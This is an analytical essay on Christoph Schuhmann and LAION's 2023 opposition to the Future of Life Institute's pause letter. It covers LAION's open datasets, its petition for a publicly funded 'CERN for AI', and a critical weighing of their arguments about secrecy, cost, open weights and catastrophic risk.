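# Christoph Schuhmann and LAION against the 2023 call to pause AI

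## The pause letter and the group that opposed it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg, opposed the pause. He had co-founded LAION, the Large-scale AI Open Network, a German non-profit association of volunteers that publishes datasets and models for anyone to use. On 29 March LAION launched a petition calling for AI research to move faster and be done in public, on a publicly funded supercomputer.

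The two sides were arguing about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released two weeks before the letter became public, and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Mehdi Cherti, a LAION co-founder, explained in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that developers first train such a model for a long time on a simple, generic task, after which it can handle new tasks with few or no examples. That first stage requires a large number of accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for the calculations that train AI models.

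A model is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. It is fully open if its training data and code are also public. OpenAI's CLIP is open but not fully open, because OpenAI released the model without the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) blamed this practice for concentrating research in a few industrial laboratories. GPT-4 is not open in either sense, since OpenAI lets customers use it only through its own servers.

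### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter" from here on, mainly asks all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium.

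FLI said a pause was needed because laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and, further off, the loss of human control over civilisation. It added that unelected technology leaders should not decide such things. LAION's members shared that last complaint but proposed a very different remedy.

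The six months were meant for work. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. The standard was high: a system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would turn their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Together with policymakers they would also speed up the building of AI governance, which for FLI meant at least:

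- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing, certification and liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption.

On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work on that list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It presented the pause as a way to gather the political will for that work. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

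Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day of publication that FLI had not explained how to measure a model's "power" or how anyone would verify a pause. The FAQ partly answered the first point by proposing the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though it named no figure. It added little on verification. The obvious tool would be tracking large pools of computing power, but FLI had listed that among the things to develop during the pause. The first pause would therefore have depended largely on trusting the laboratories' own claims that they were complying.

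The request was also narrower than many of its critics thought. FLI wrote in the FAQ that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development, or to the use of products already on the market, and that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) that OpenAI and Google could have kept collecting data, fine-tuning their models and connecting them to other software during the pause. They could also have used the idle accelerators to improve GPT-4, then trained its successor six months later with better methods. Mowshowitz, who on balance favoured the letter, expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress and valued it mainly as practice in coordination. He worried instead about FLI's statement that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that the effects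 would be positive. Few new technologies could pass that test in advance, and he thought it came close to a ban.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had a training run to stop. WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), quoted a version of the letter that described GPT-5 as already in training. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text omits the phrase. FLI did not propose a stop to AI research in general, so arguments against such a stop do not address the letter's proposal. Critics can still argue that a short pause would lead to longer and wider ones.

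FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and FLI's copy of 5 May 2023 gives 27,565. The early figures are uncertain because somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready and pranksters added false names. FLI later vouched for the prominent signatories at the top of the list.

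People who agreed on little else objected to the letter the same day. Kahn's article quotes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought it unworkable without government enforcement, which he also opposed. It also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the danger had always been the concentration of power in people's hands, not AI that was too powerful. LAION's reply shared elements of both objections.

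### LAION and its datasets

LAION grew out of Schuhmann's reaction to DALL-E, an OpenAI program that draws images from written descriptions. When OpenAI presented it in January 2021, he was impressed and alarmed. He told Bloomberg that he saw at once how bad it would be for society if two or three companies controlled such technology (*A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns*, 2023, republished in full by Gulf News). He had taught himself machine learning through online courses, and he started asking on Discord, a chat platform, what it would take to build an open equivalent. An independent programmer had already written code that imitated DALL-E, but nobody outside the companies had enough data to train it.

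Schuhmann suggested taking the data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. Many web pages attach a short description to each image, for instance so that software can read it aloud to blind users. LAION's program collected each image's address and description, then ran the image and description through CLIP, which turns each into a list of numbers. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the better the description fits the image. For the first dataset, the volunteers discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement.

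In an interview with the developer platform devmio before the petition, Schuhmann recalled writing "a huge spaghetti code" and asking who wanted to help. A volunteer who turned out to be 15 wrote the server that handed out small jobs to about 50 free online notebooks. Within weeks the group had three million image-text pairs, more than a well-known Google dataset of 2019, and strangers began to lend spare machines. After three months it had 413 million. Schuhmann (2021) announced the result on 20 August in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, warning that nobody had curated the data and that it was for research only.

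Its successor, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Schuhmann and colleagues started from about 50 billion candidates and discarded roughly nine in ten. To check the quality of the data, they trained their own versions of CLIP on it and compared them with OpenAI's on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph. At the largest size they compared, the model trained on LAION's English pairs got 75.2 per cent right, against 75.6 per cent for OpenAI's original. This replicated a closed laboratory's result and was the best evidence LAION had in 2023 that outsiders could keep up. But the model they reproduced dated from 2021, and they had used OpenAI's own CLIP to filter the data. They could not have built the dataset in this way if OpenAI had not released CLIP, and they thank the company for it in the paper.

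LAION-5B is a table of image links and captions, with scores for such things as watermarks and pornography. It does not contain the images themselves. LAION advised against using it in finished products without careful checks, and researchers later found illegal images through its links.

Companies used the data anyway. Schuhmann had trained a small model to rate how attractive an image is, and in 2022 he sent the highest-rated part of LAION-5B to Robin Rombach, a researcher in Heidelberg. Rombach's team used it to train the first prototype of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, a start-up founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and it became one of the best-known open models of its time. Google also trained its Imagen generator partly on LAION data. *LAION Roars* (2023), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,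 estimates that the volunteers themselves spent about $10,000.

Schuhmann chairs the association unpaid. He told Bloomberg that he had turned down job offers from several companies because he wanted LAION to stay independent. He knew how to set up a non-profit from making tutorials on founding independent schools. He describes the legal body as little more than a bank account beside a large chat community, which had about 20,000 members in spring 2023, according to Hahn's *Open-source AI* (2023). Seven people count as founders. One of them, Jenia Jitsev, is LAION's scientific director and leads a research group at the supercomputing centre in Jülich, in western Germany.

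### Borrowed computers

Training models on links takes far more computing power than collecting them. Cherti estimated that the first stage of training, even at a comparatively small scale, takes at least 300,000 GPU hours, or 34 years on a single chip. LAION owned no machine that could do this, so it borrowed computing power from three lenders.

Stability AI was the private backer. Mostaque joined LAION's Discord server towards the end of 2021, when LAION-5B was about 70 per cent complete, and offered to pay for computing power. The volunteers thought he was a crank until the access codes arrived. By early 2023 his company had a cluster of about 5,600 GPUs. Approved LAION members could use any that were idle, but Stability AI could take them back when it needed them. Stability AI also gave some money, as did Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

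Jülich lent time on JUWELS, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, with about 4,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Schuhmann and colleagues used 128 to 400 of them to train their CLIP models. In the United States, LAION joined a project that won time on Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The INCITE Project's *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI* puts the award at 5.9 million GPU hours, equivalent to roughly 670 GPUs running continuously for a year. LAION shared this time with half a dozen partners under Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal.

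These are large grants by academic standards, but Jitsev told Hahn that they were still too small next to what the industrial laboratories had. The petition was meant to fix this shortage more than any shortage of data or skill. Because of the shortage, nothing LAION was training in March 2023 came near GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected the group's own work.

LAION's main private backer, Mostaque, signed the pause letter and told WIRED that it was time to set commercial priorities aside and assess the technology "rather than race to an uncertain future". Not everyone at his company agreed. Hahn lists David Ha, then Stability AI's head of strategy, among the supporters of LAION's petition, along with Rombach. Critics in the art world had called LAION a satellite of Stability AI. Schuhmann denied this to devmio, pointing out that the company had approached LAION when LAION-5B was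 almost finished. The split over the letter partly supports him, since a front organisation would be unlikely to campaign against its backer's public position within hours. But LAION had its own interest in the debate, because it relied on donated computing time and was about to ask governments for much more.

### March 2023

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. Its technical report gives no details of the model's size, architecture or training data.
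- **22 March:** FLI dates the pause letter, which it holds back from general publication for another week.
- **23 March:** OpenAI announces plug-ins that connect ChatGPT to other software and to the web.
- **27 March:** The Jülich research centre publishes its interview with Jitsev and Cherti, who complain that companies develop AI behind closed doors, where other scientists cannot test the results.
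- **29 March:** The pause letter makes headlines around the world. On the same day Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, reply that slowing down would drive advanced work into the dark, and call for an international public supercomputer instead.

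## The petition LAION published in reply

LAION addressed its petition, *Securing Our Digital Future*, to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Its authors were Schuhmann, Jitsev and two other members, Huu Nguyen and Robert Kaczmarczyk. They asked for a CERN for AI, that is, a publicly funded international facility for large-scale AI research, named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Most of the text is about who controls AI and how the facility would change that. The pause comes up in a single paragraph near the end. The argument has four steps:

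1. A few companies already control the strongest models. Universities, public agencies and whole countries are coming to depend on them, although the companies are neither transparent nor accountable to the public.
2. Slowing down would not stop these companies, or states, from going on. They would work in secret, and public researchers would be less able to examine advanced systems.
3. Open research finds dangers sooner. People who have a model's weights and training data can study what it has learned. Customers who reach it only through a company's servers cannot.
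4. Governments should therefore build a shared facility that can train models like GPT-4, and make those models open.

Schuhmann and colleagues present the first step as a fact about March 2023. They predict that a pause would bring more secrecy and less scrutiny, but do not say outright that it would concentrate power further. They leave the reader to infer that the companies' lead would grow if they carried on in private while universities had to stop. That follows only if a pause would have stopped the universities.

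The petition exists in two wordings, both dated 29 March. One is on LAION's own site, and the other, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), is on openPetition, the platform that collected the signatures. The version on LAION's site is more sympathetic to the people who signed the pause letter but more certain that they were wrong. It calls slowing down "understandable but untenable" and says it "will" harm both safety and progress. *Securing Our Digital Future* calls slowing down "misguided" and says it "might" harm both.

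LAION gives no reason to think that some laboratory would have cheated within six months, which it needed to do to claim that a pause will drive work underground. Showing that laboratories could cheat would support only the claim that a pause might do so. The openPetition text also names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as the monopolists, while the text on LAION's site mentions only large corporations.

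### A machine with 100,000 accelerators

LAION wanted at least 100,000 of the latest accelerators, about 25 times as many as JUWELS had. In *Top researchers on the AI Act* (2023), Hahn gives an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 GPUs for several weeks. The proposed machine would have had at least four times as many, so that several groups could run large experiments at once.

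Jitsev told Hahn that such a machine has to stand in one place because the chips exchange data throughout a training run, and connections between sites are far slower than those inside a single machine. He estimated that spreading GPT-4's training over five sites with 5,000 GPUs each would have made it at least ten times slower. The comparison with CERN fits because physicists also travel to a machine that their own universities could not afford. AI had a precedent in the BigScience project, in which research groups in many places shared one French public supercomputer, Jean Zay, to train a language model called BLOOM.

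Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, supported public computing but doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site. He also thought Europe would need several large clusters, because one project could occupy a single cluster for months.

The petition proposed that experts in machine learning and supercomputing run the facility and that democratically elected institutions oversee it. In an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, Schuhmann imagined a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses, elected by politicians and scientists "without years of bureaucracy". The board would quickly decide which applicants got computing time, provided they passed "basic security checks". Before the petition, he had told devmio that users should have to publish all their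 papers, models and datasets under a fully open licence. Companies could still do fine-tuning and other commercially sensitive work on their own computers.

The facility would also contain safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biological laboratories. Leading experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. They would study developments that most scientists expected to harm society, and design countermeasures in time. The results would go to other researchers and to the public.

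The petition does not specify what should happen to a model that turned out to be dangerous. A biological laboratory has security levels to keep dangerous material inside, but LAION wanted the facility's models to be open, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The overseers could decide to withhold it, but the facility would then be keeping its strongest models to itself, which is what LAION objected to in companies.

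### The price

The petition gives no cost. Schuhmann gave at least four estimates elsewhere, including one in his undated slide deck *Democratizing AI through community organizing*.

| Where he gave it | What it would buy | Estimate | Cost of 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| devmio, before the petition | an open-source supercomputer of unstated size | about €1 billion | not given |
| Smith, 26 April 2023 | a public AI supercomputer of unstated size | $1–5 billion | not given |
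| Hahn, spring 2023 | 25,000 GPUs | about €2 billion | €8 billion, if cost rises in proportion |
| Schuhmann, undated slides | 100,000 GPUs | about $5 billion | about $5 billion |

The lowest figure may have been for a smaller machine. The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because they differ by more than half for the same number of chips. Schuhmann did not break down either figure, so the difference could come from the type of chip, the building, the electricity or the staff. Multiplying by four is also crude, because large buyers get discounts but networks become more complex as they grow.

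Even the low figures were large for European research. According to Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024), the European Commission planned to put €1 billion a year into AI through two of its main funding schemes. At €8 billion, the machine would have taken eight years of that money. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, later estimated that a world-class AI developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That estimate is for a whole organisation rather than a computer, but LAION wanted an organisation able to keep up with the companies.

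### What the pause would have stopped

The pause letter covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and no public institution was close to doing that. If the estimate of 25,000 GPUs is right, JUWELS would have needed about six times as long as OpenAI to train a model of GPT-4's size, even with no other users on the machine. According to Hahn, LAION first wanted to build open replicas of models as powerful as GPT-4, not more powerful ones, so that goal also fell outside the letter's request. The six-month pause would have ended long before any government had chosen a site for the new machine.

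The pause, as FLI described it, would therefore have stopped almost no public research. LAION warned on its own site against impeding "public AI development", but FLI wanted public money for safety research. OpenAI's own secrecy, which came before the letter, kept outsiders from examining GPT-4. LAION would have had a stronger case if it had argued that a six-month pause might turn into lasting restrictions on large-scale computing, which could have blocked the new facility.

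The warning about secrecy holds up better, and others made it independently. Andreas Krause, chair of ETH Zurich's AI centre, said in ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency* that nobody could prevent laboratories from continuing covertly during a moratorium. He said that work that had been fairly open would then become inaccessible, and outsiders could hardly tell what data a model had learned from or what biases it had picked up. Krause added that there were already signs of this, which weakens the case against the pause, because if companies were closing up anyway, a pause would be responsible only for any secrecy it added. It could still have added some, since a company that had publicly promised to stop could not announce the results of a hidden training run, and researchers would have learned of a more capable system later than they otherwise would.

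How likely this was depends on whether anyone could have detected cheating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how government inspectors might use AI to search company records, question employees and examine data centres in person, which could make it extremely difficult to train a large model unnoticed. If, as Jitsev's point about connections implies, a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, inspectors would have few places to watch, although they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. No such inspectorate existed in March 2023. The secrecy argument was strong against the voluntary pause that laboratories could have begun that spring, but much weaker against a pause with inspections.

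LAION's history offers evidence for the third step, the claim that open research finds risks sooner. Because LAION-5B is public, a group called Have I Been Trained could build a tool that lets artists check whether the dataset includes their work. Schuhmann told devmio that people could use the same index to trace unwanted pictures of themselves and ask websites to remove them. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with DALL-E's training data. Jitsev also hoped that researchers would use open foundation models to build a model to check other models against safety criteria.

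Openness also helps people with worse intentions. Analytics India Magazine's *‘Pause of Giant AI Experiments’ is A Misguided Approach* pointed out that Stability AI barred users from making sexual images with Stable Diffusion, but that developers had found ways to do it anyway. Finding a fault sooner is most useful when someone can fix it everywhere, but the publisher of an open model cannot repair copies that other people hold.

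### A signatory who wanted both

Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, signed the pause letter but also wanted a facility much like LAION's. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said the six-month pause should serve to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He also complained that Microsoft and Google led the field more or less alone. He proposed a European "CERN for AI", open to researchers worldwide, which he thought would cost about €10 billion. He cited Airbus as a precedent, because most experts had thought a new European aircraft maker stood no chance against Boeing.

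In June 2023, CLAIRE (2023), a confederation of European AI laboratories that Hoos co-founded, called for a "massive, well coordinated, public effort on AI". It argued, as he had, that AI was too important to leave to industry.

A pause and a public facility are compatible, since governments could have spent the six months planning a machine that would take years to build. Nothing in the facility's design required the companies to keep training in the meantime, although LAION presented it as something to do "rather than" slow down.

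The two demands would have clashed once the facility was ready to train a model stronger than GPT-4. FLI wanted audited safety protocols in place before anyone trained such a model, and LAION wanted to publish the result. Hoos faced the same problem when he proposed an open-source European model in 2024. Science|Business reported that some people in AI safety did not want another powerful system, even a public one, and that some scientists feared terrorists would strip the safeguards from open models and use them to make biological weapons. Hoos answered that a public developer would be more careful because it would not have to rush out products to please investors. That is a fair point about how the model would be built, but it does not address what strangers could do with the published weights.

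In February 2026, Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens were still calling for a centre founded by treaty, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They judged that the EU's existing initiatives fell short of one.

### Reception and result

The named supporters were mostly academics. Hahn lists the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, the deep-learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt, Konrad Körding of the University of Pennsylvania and Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Intel. Irina Rish and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Both already had ties to LAION, so their support was unsurprising. Academics who cannot get enough computing time have an obvious interest in a public supercomputer, and they are also best placed to know how severe the shortage is.

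In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European organisation that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, welcomed the proposal. EU politicians were then busy with the AI Act, and Tarkowski thought LAION had shown that they should build public capacity as well as regulate companies. He thought the petition proposed to democratise AI in two ways, by having elected institutions oversee its development and by giving everyone access to the technology. He hoped public oversight would answer the criticism that open models cannot be responsible.

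The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald objected to FLI's description of the danger. He told Hahn that worrying about losing control to algorithms was pointless because programs have neither intentions nor an instinct for power. "Their makers, however, have these in abundance," he said. He thought society was losing control to a few managers and billionaires whose decisions shaped the future without public debate. As long as that continued, he argued, research on ethics and on the effects of AI would remain toothless.

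This is the best philosophical support for LAION's first step, but it does not answer FLI's concern. A system can escape its makers' control, as FLI feared, without seeking power. Society could lose control in both ways at once.

Public commenters were more critical. openPetition let visitors post arguments for and against, and several opponents accused LAION of building its datasets from stolen work. Others feared that faster progress would end in catastrophe. One critic signed as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon, the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher. This critic agreed that science needed such a facility but thought that the petition oversold large language models and that they were too untruthful for most uses.

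On 28 April, while the petition was still open, LAION sent a separate letter, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, to about nine members of the European Parliament, mainly to protect open-source developers from the AI Act. The letter repeats the petition's demand for public supercomputers, this time with the German AI Association and the research network ELLIS among the supporters.

The petition had 3,627 signatures when collection ended on 28 June 2023, well short of its target of 10,000 and about an eighth of what the pause letter had gathered by early May. It had passed 2,000 when The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* reported on it, with more than two months left. openPetition lists 1 June 2023 as the submission date, four weeks before collection ended, but also says the petitioner never submitted the petition, so it is unclear whether any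 of the governments LAION had addressed ever received it.

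## Schuhmann's own arguments against slowing down

LAION's petition discussed the pause in only one paragraph. Schuhmann said much more about it in interviews, and he had rejected slowing down before FLI asked for it.

### Five interviews, two of them before the letter

Schuhmann's earliest arguments against slowing down are in a podcast conversation with Alan Chan, then a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Two of the chapter headings are "Regulating Generative Models Won't Lead Anywhere" and "Instead of Slowing Down, Deploy Carefully, Always Double Check". The episode list of Trazzi's *The Inside View* (2024) links the conversation to a debate at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, about whether the existential risk from AI (roughly, the chance that it destroys humanity) is above 10 per cent. The list gives no year, but the conversation covers how LAION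 collected billions of image-text pairs, which means LAION-5B, and the episode came out before another that Trazzi posted in July 2023, so the conference was the one in late 2022.

The devmio interview appeared in English on 21 June 2023 as *AI as a Superpower*, but according to an editor's note, it took place before the petition, and so before the pause letter became public. In it, Schuhmann already said that the technology "is coming one way or another".

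Schuhmann's arguments about human nature and about dependence on a few companies predate the pause letter. His cancer examples and his warning about China and Russia come from interviews he gave after it. Smith spoke to him in April 2023, Hahn that spring, and Hessie Jones in November for *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman Has GRAVE Implications*, a podcast from the Canadian business incubator Altitude Accelerator.

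### Who would keep going

Schuhmann told Smith that legislating a slowdown "is a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". He expected companies like OpenAI to continue their research even if they could not release the result as a new model. In November he also argued that if the United States and the EU banned AI research, China and Russia would carry on, and he did not want either of them to lead.

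The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had answers to the separate problems of cheating at home and competition from abroad. It argued that very few organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4. Schuhmann's own slides support this, since they put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. FLI also believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. But a company that suspected a competitor of training in secret would have the same reason to continue.

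FLI replied to the concern about foreign rivals that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. If rivals kept their pace during the pause, the first claim holds only if they started more than six months behind, and FLI did not estimate the gap. It did ask for a pause by "all key actors", which would have included any Chinese laboratory close to GPT-4.

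Schuhmann was also describing whole countries banning AI research, which goes much further than FLI's request. A ban with no end date would eventually erase any lead. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a longer pause, disputed even this on Trazzi's podcast, where one chapter of her interview is titled "China Won't Be Racing Just Yet So The US Should Pause".

The argument about rivals fits badly with open models. If Chinese leadership in AI is dangerous, it is strange to publish model weights that a Chinese laboratory can download on the day of release. This did not seem to trouble Schuhmann, who in November wanted public institutions to provide foundation models in the United States, the EU and perhaps India, and said he would not mind one in China. He seems to have objected to any one power keeping the lead, which is closer to his argument about dependence. Jitsev told Hahn that the case for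 transparent research did not depend on there being hostile states.

Schuhmann had better evidence against long restrictions. He told Jones that OpenAI was too busy adding GPUs to look for cheaper methods, and that people with few resources would find them within three or four years. He pointed to Orca, a model Microsoft had trained on GPT-4's output. It had only 13 billion weights and was weaker than GPT-4, but much better than earlier models of its size. Microsoft did not release it, so a newcomer to the field organised volunteers to build an open version of the training data.

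If methods keep needing less computing power, a limit on computing power will catch fewer of the models it was meant to stop. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and more groups would fall under it each time. That is a serious problem for a pause of several years, but it hardly matters over six months. Orca also learned from GPT-4, so it is evidence of how quickly others can follow the leading model, not of whether they can overtake it.

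### Superpowers and magic wands

Schuhmann asked devmio's readers to replace "AI" with "superpowers" in the sentence "AI should be open source". He thought it would then be obvious why a few companies and governments should not have all the superpowers. He said someone with a dark view of the world might expect 10, 20 or 30 per cent of people to do terrible things with superpowers, and so want the state to control the powers. Schuhmann thought most people were "relatively nice" and that, if everyone had superpowers, the decent majority could stop the others or limit the damage.

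Smith asked Schuhmann whether a public supercomputer was like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann answered that people design weapons to cause damage, whereas an AI model is more like a magic wand, which some would misuse but most would use to make the public safer. He cited computer viruses, which people in the 1990s had feared would overwhelm the internet. He said this did not happen because most users have an interest in keeping the internet safe.

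By November he was arguing that people who think the harm from mistakes outweighs what we learn from them will make control their main aim and end up with a surveillance state. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had recently left Google. According to Schuhmann, Hinton had proposed in a lecture that passing off AI-generated content as real should be punished like counterfeiting money. Schuhmann imagined an internet police force hunting down teenagers. He added that nobody could foresee next year's risks, so it was better to make people resilient than to write rules against today's.

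But someone can believe that nearly everyone is decent and still oppose wide access. If a billion people can use a dangerous tool and one in a million wants to kill with it, there are 1,000 attackers. Whether the rest can stop them depends on what the tool does. One programmer can write a fix for a computer virus, and millions of machines can install it within days. An attacker with an engineered disease needs to succeed only once, and the disease then spreads while scientists develop a vaccine, factories make it and nurses give it to people one at a time.

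In its FAQ, FLI gave the example of researchers who showed in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could instead design new biochemical weapons. The magic wand comparison does not answer this example, because the model's makers had not meant it as a weapon either.

Some people who share Schuhmann's commitment to openness have come to worry about this. Lawrence Lessig founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work freely, and used to sit on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares publishing a model's weights to giving away a bomb that people may not be able to defuse. Emil Wallner, a developer who favours open source and faster progress, told Trazzi in 2024 that he had changed his mind about one thing, whether AI could enable exploits that spread quickly.

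Even in software, having many defenders does not always keep a system secure. Schuhmann told Hahn that open source works better because more people are involved. Hahn countered with the example of Log4j, a widely used open-source component that had suffered a serious security failure.

Schuhmann gave devmio a stronger reason for openness. If only a few large laboratories had image generators, they would perfect them in private. Then the technology would leak, or someone would copy it, and society would face convincing fakes unprepared. Releasing weaker models early, he argued, gives people time to adjust. This argument is persuasive for fake photographs, which people can learn to distrust, but less so for biological weapons, which people cannot adjust to by living through a few small attacks.

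### Three years without a cure

Schuhmann complained to Jones that almost no one thinks about the risk of holding AI back. If AI could help find a cure for cancer three years sooner, he argued, a ban or heavy regulation would cause the deaths of everyone who died of cancer in those three years. He had earlier described to Smith a hypothetical AI that could cure cancer within five years, but whose makers decided not to release it because of a 0.001 per cent chance of disaster. He asked how anyone should weigh the cure against the risk, and said he could not decide this alone and it needed a democratic process.

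Schuhmann did not do the sum, but it is simple enough to work as an illustration. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would cure every case, a delay of three years costs 30 million lives. There are about 8 billion people, so 30 million deaths equal a 0.375 per cent chance of everyone dying:

10 million × 3 ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 per cent

A three-year delay can therefore be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. The six-month pause that FLI asked for would lead to 5 million deaths, so its threshold is about 0.06 points.

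Schuhmann's estimate of the risk makes delay a terrible idea. Even if his "disaster" means that everyone dies, a 0.001 per cent chance of it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Cancer kills that many people in about three days, so removing the whole risk would justify a delay of about three days.

But many people who have thought about AI risk put it far higher. Two other guests on Trazzi's podcast estimated the chance that AI would destroy humanity. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, said 7 per cent. Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at the open-source research group EleutherAI, said 90 per cent. The table shows how much of the risk a delay would have to remove to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

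| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Share a six-month delay must remove | Share a three-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Schuhmann's example) | 80,000 | more than all of it | more than all of it |
| 1% | 80 million | 6% | 38% |
| 7% (Grace) | 560 million | 0.9% | 5% |
| 90% (Huebner) | 7.2 billion | 0.07% | 0.4% |

Someone who agrees with Grace should accept a six-month delay if it removes even one hundredth of the risk. Schuhmann offered 0.001 per cent as a hypothetical and gave no evidence for it. FLI gave no probability in its FAQ, and no estimate of how much risk six months of work would remove. If the pause had driven research into secrecy, as LAION feared, it might have raised the risk, and then no number in the first column would justify it.

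The calculation favors Schuhmann in some ways, because it assumes that AI will cure all cancers at once and that every month without a model stronger than GPT-4 delays the cure by a month. FLI's pause would not have affected most medical research, and if Mowshowitz was right that it would hardly have slowed progress, it would also have caused few deaths.

In other ways the calculation understates the harm of delay. Schuhmann hoped that AI would let everyone, including teachers and supermarket cashiers, live in good health to 100 or 120. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could prevent all these deaths, a six-month delay would lead to 30 million deaths, the same number as a three-year delay in curing cancer. The threshold would therefore also be 0.375 percentage points, still far below Grace's 7 per cent.

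Hahn linked fear of AI catastrophe to longtermism, which she described as a willingness to accept disadvantages for people today in pursuit of goals 100,000 years away. The sum above does not assume longtermism, since it counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would make extinction worse and so strengthen the case for delay.

Schuhmann's appeal to a democratic process is reasonable, but it conflicts with his claim that a slowdown is a lost battle. Voters who weigh the chance of a cure against the risk of a catastrophe may decide to wait, and the process works only if their government can act on that decision.

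### Five or six providers

Schuhmann told Smith that he worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and the inequality that would follow if big companies controlled the technology. He also expected physical dangers, such as AI that could control human-shaped robots within a decade.

Schuhmann argued in his slides that control would end up in few hands because training was so expensive that a developer had to sell its model worldwide to earn the money back. He told Hahn it was an illusion to think that even worldwide sales would cover computing power and salaries. If he was right, only companies with other large sources of income could stay in the business.

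The customers would then depend on them. Schuhmann told devmio that a provider could, for example, cut a customer off at any time, refuse a task it considered unethical, or permanently block someone whose request competed with a Microsoft product. In November he worried that a company's assistant might help its user become a kinder person while subtly steering that user towards the company's own products. He wanted people to be able to run an assistant on their own computers and align it with their own values, and thought this should be a human right.

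He also doubted that the companies were the best judges of safety. With five or six providers, he said, everyone has to trust that a profit-making company has hired better safety researchers than the rest of the scientific community put together.

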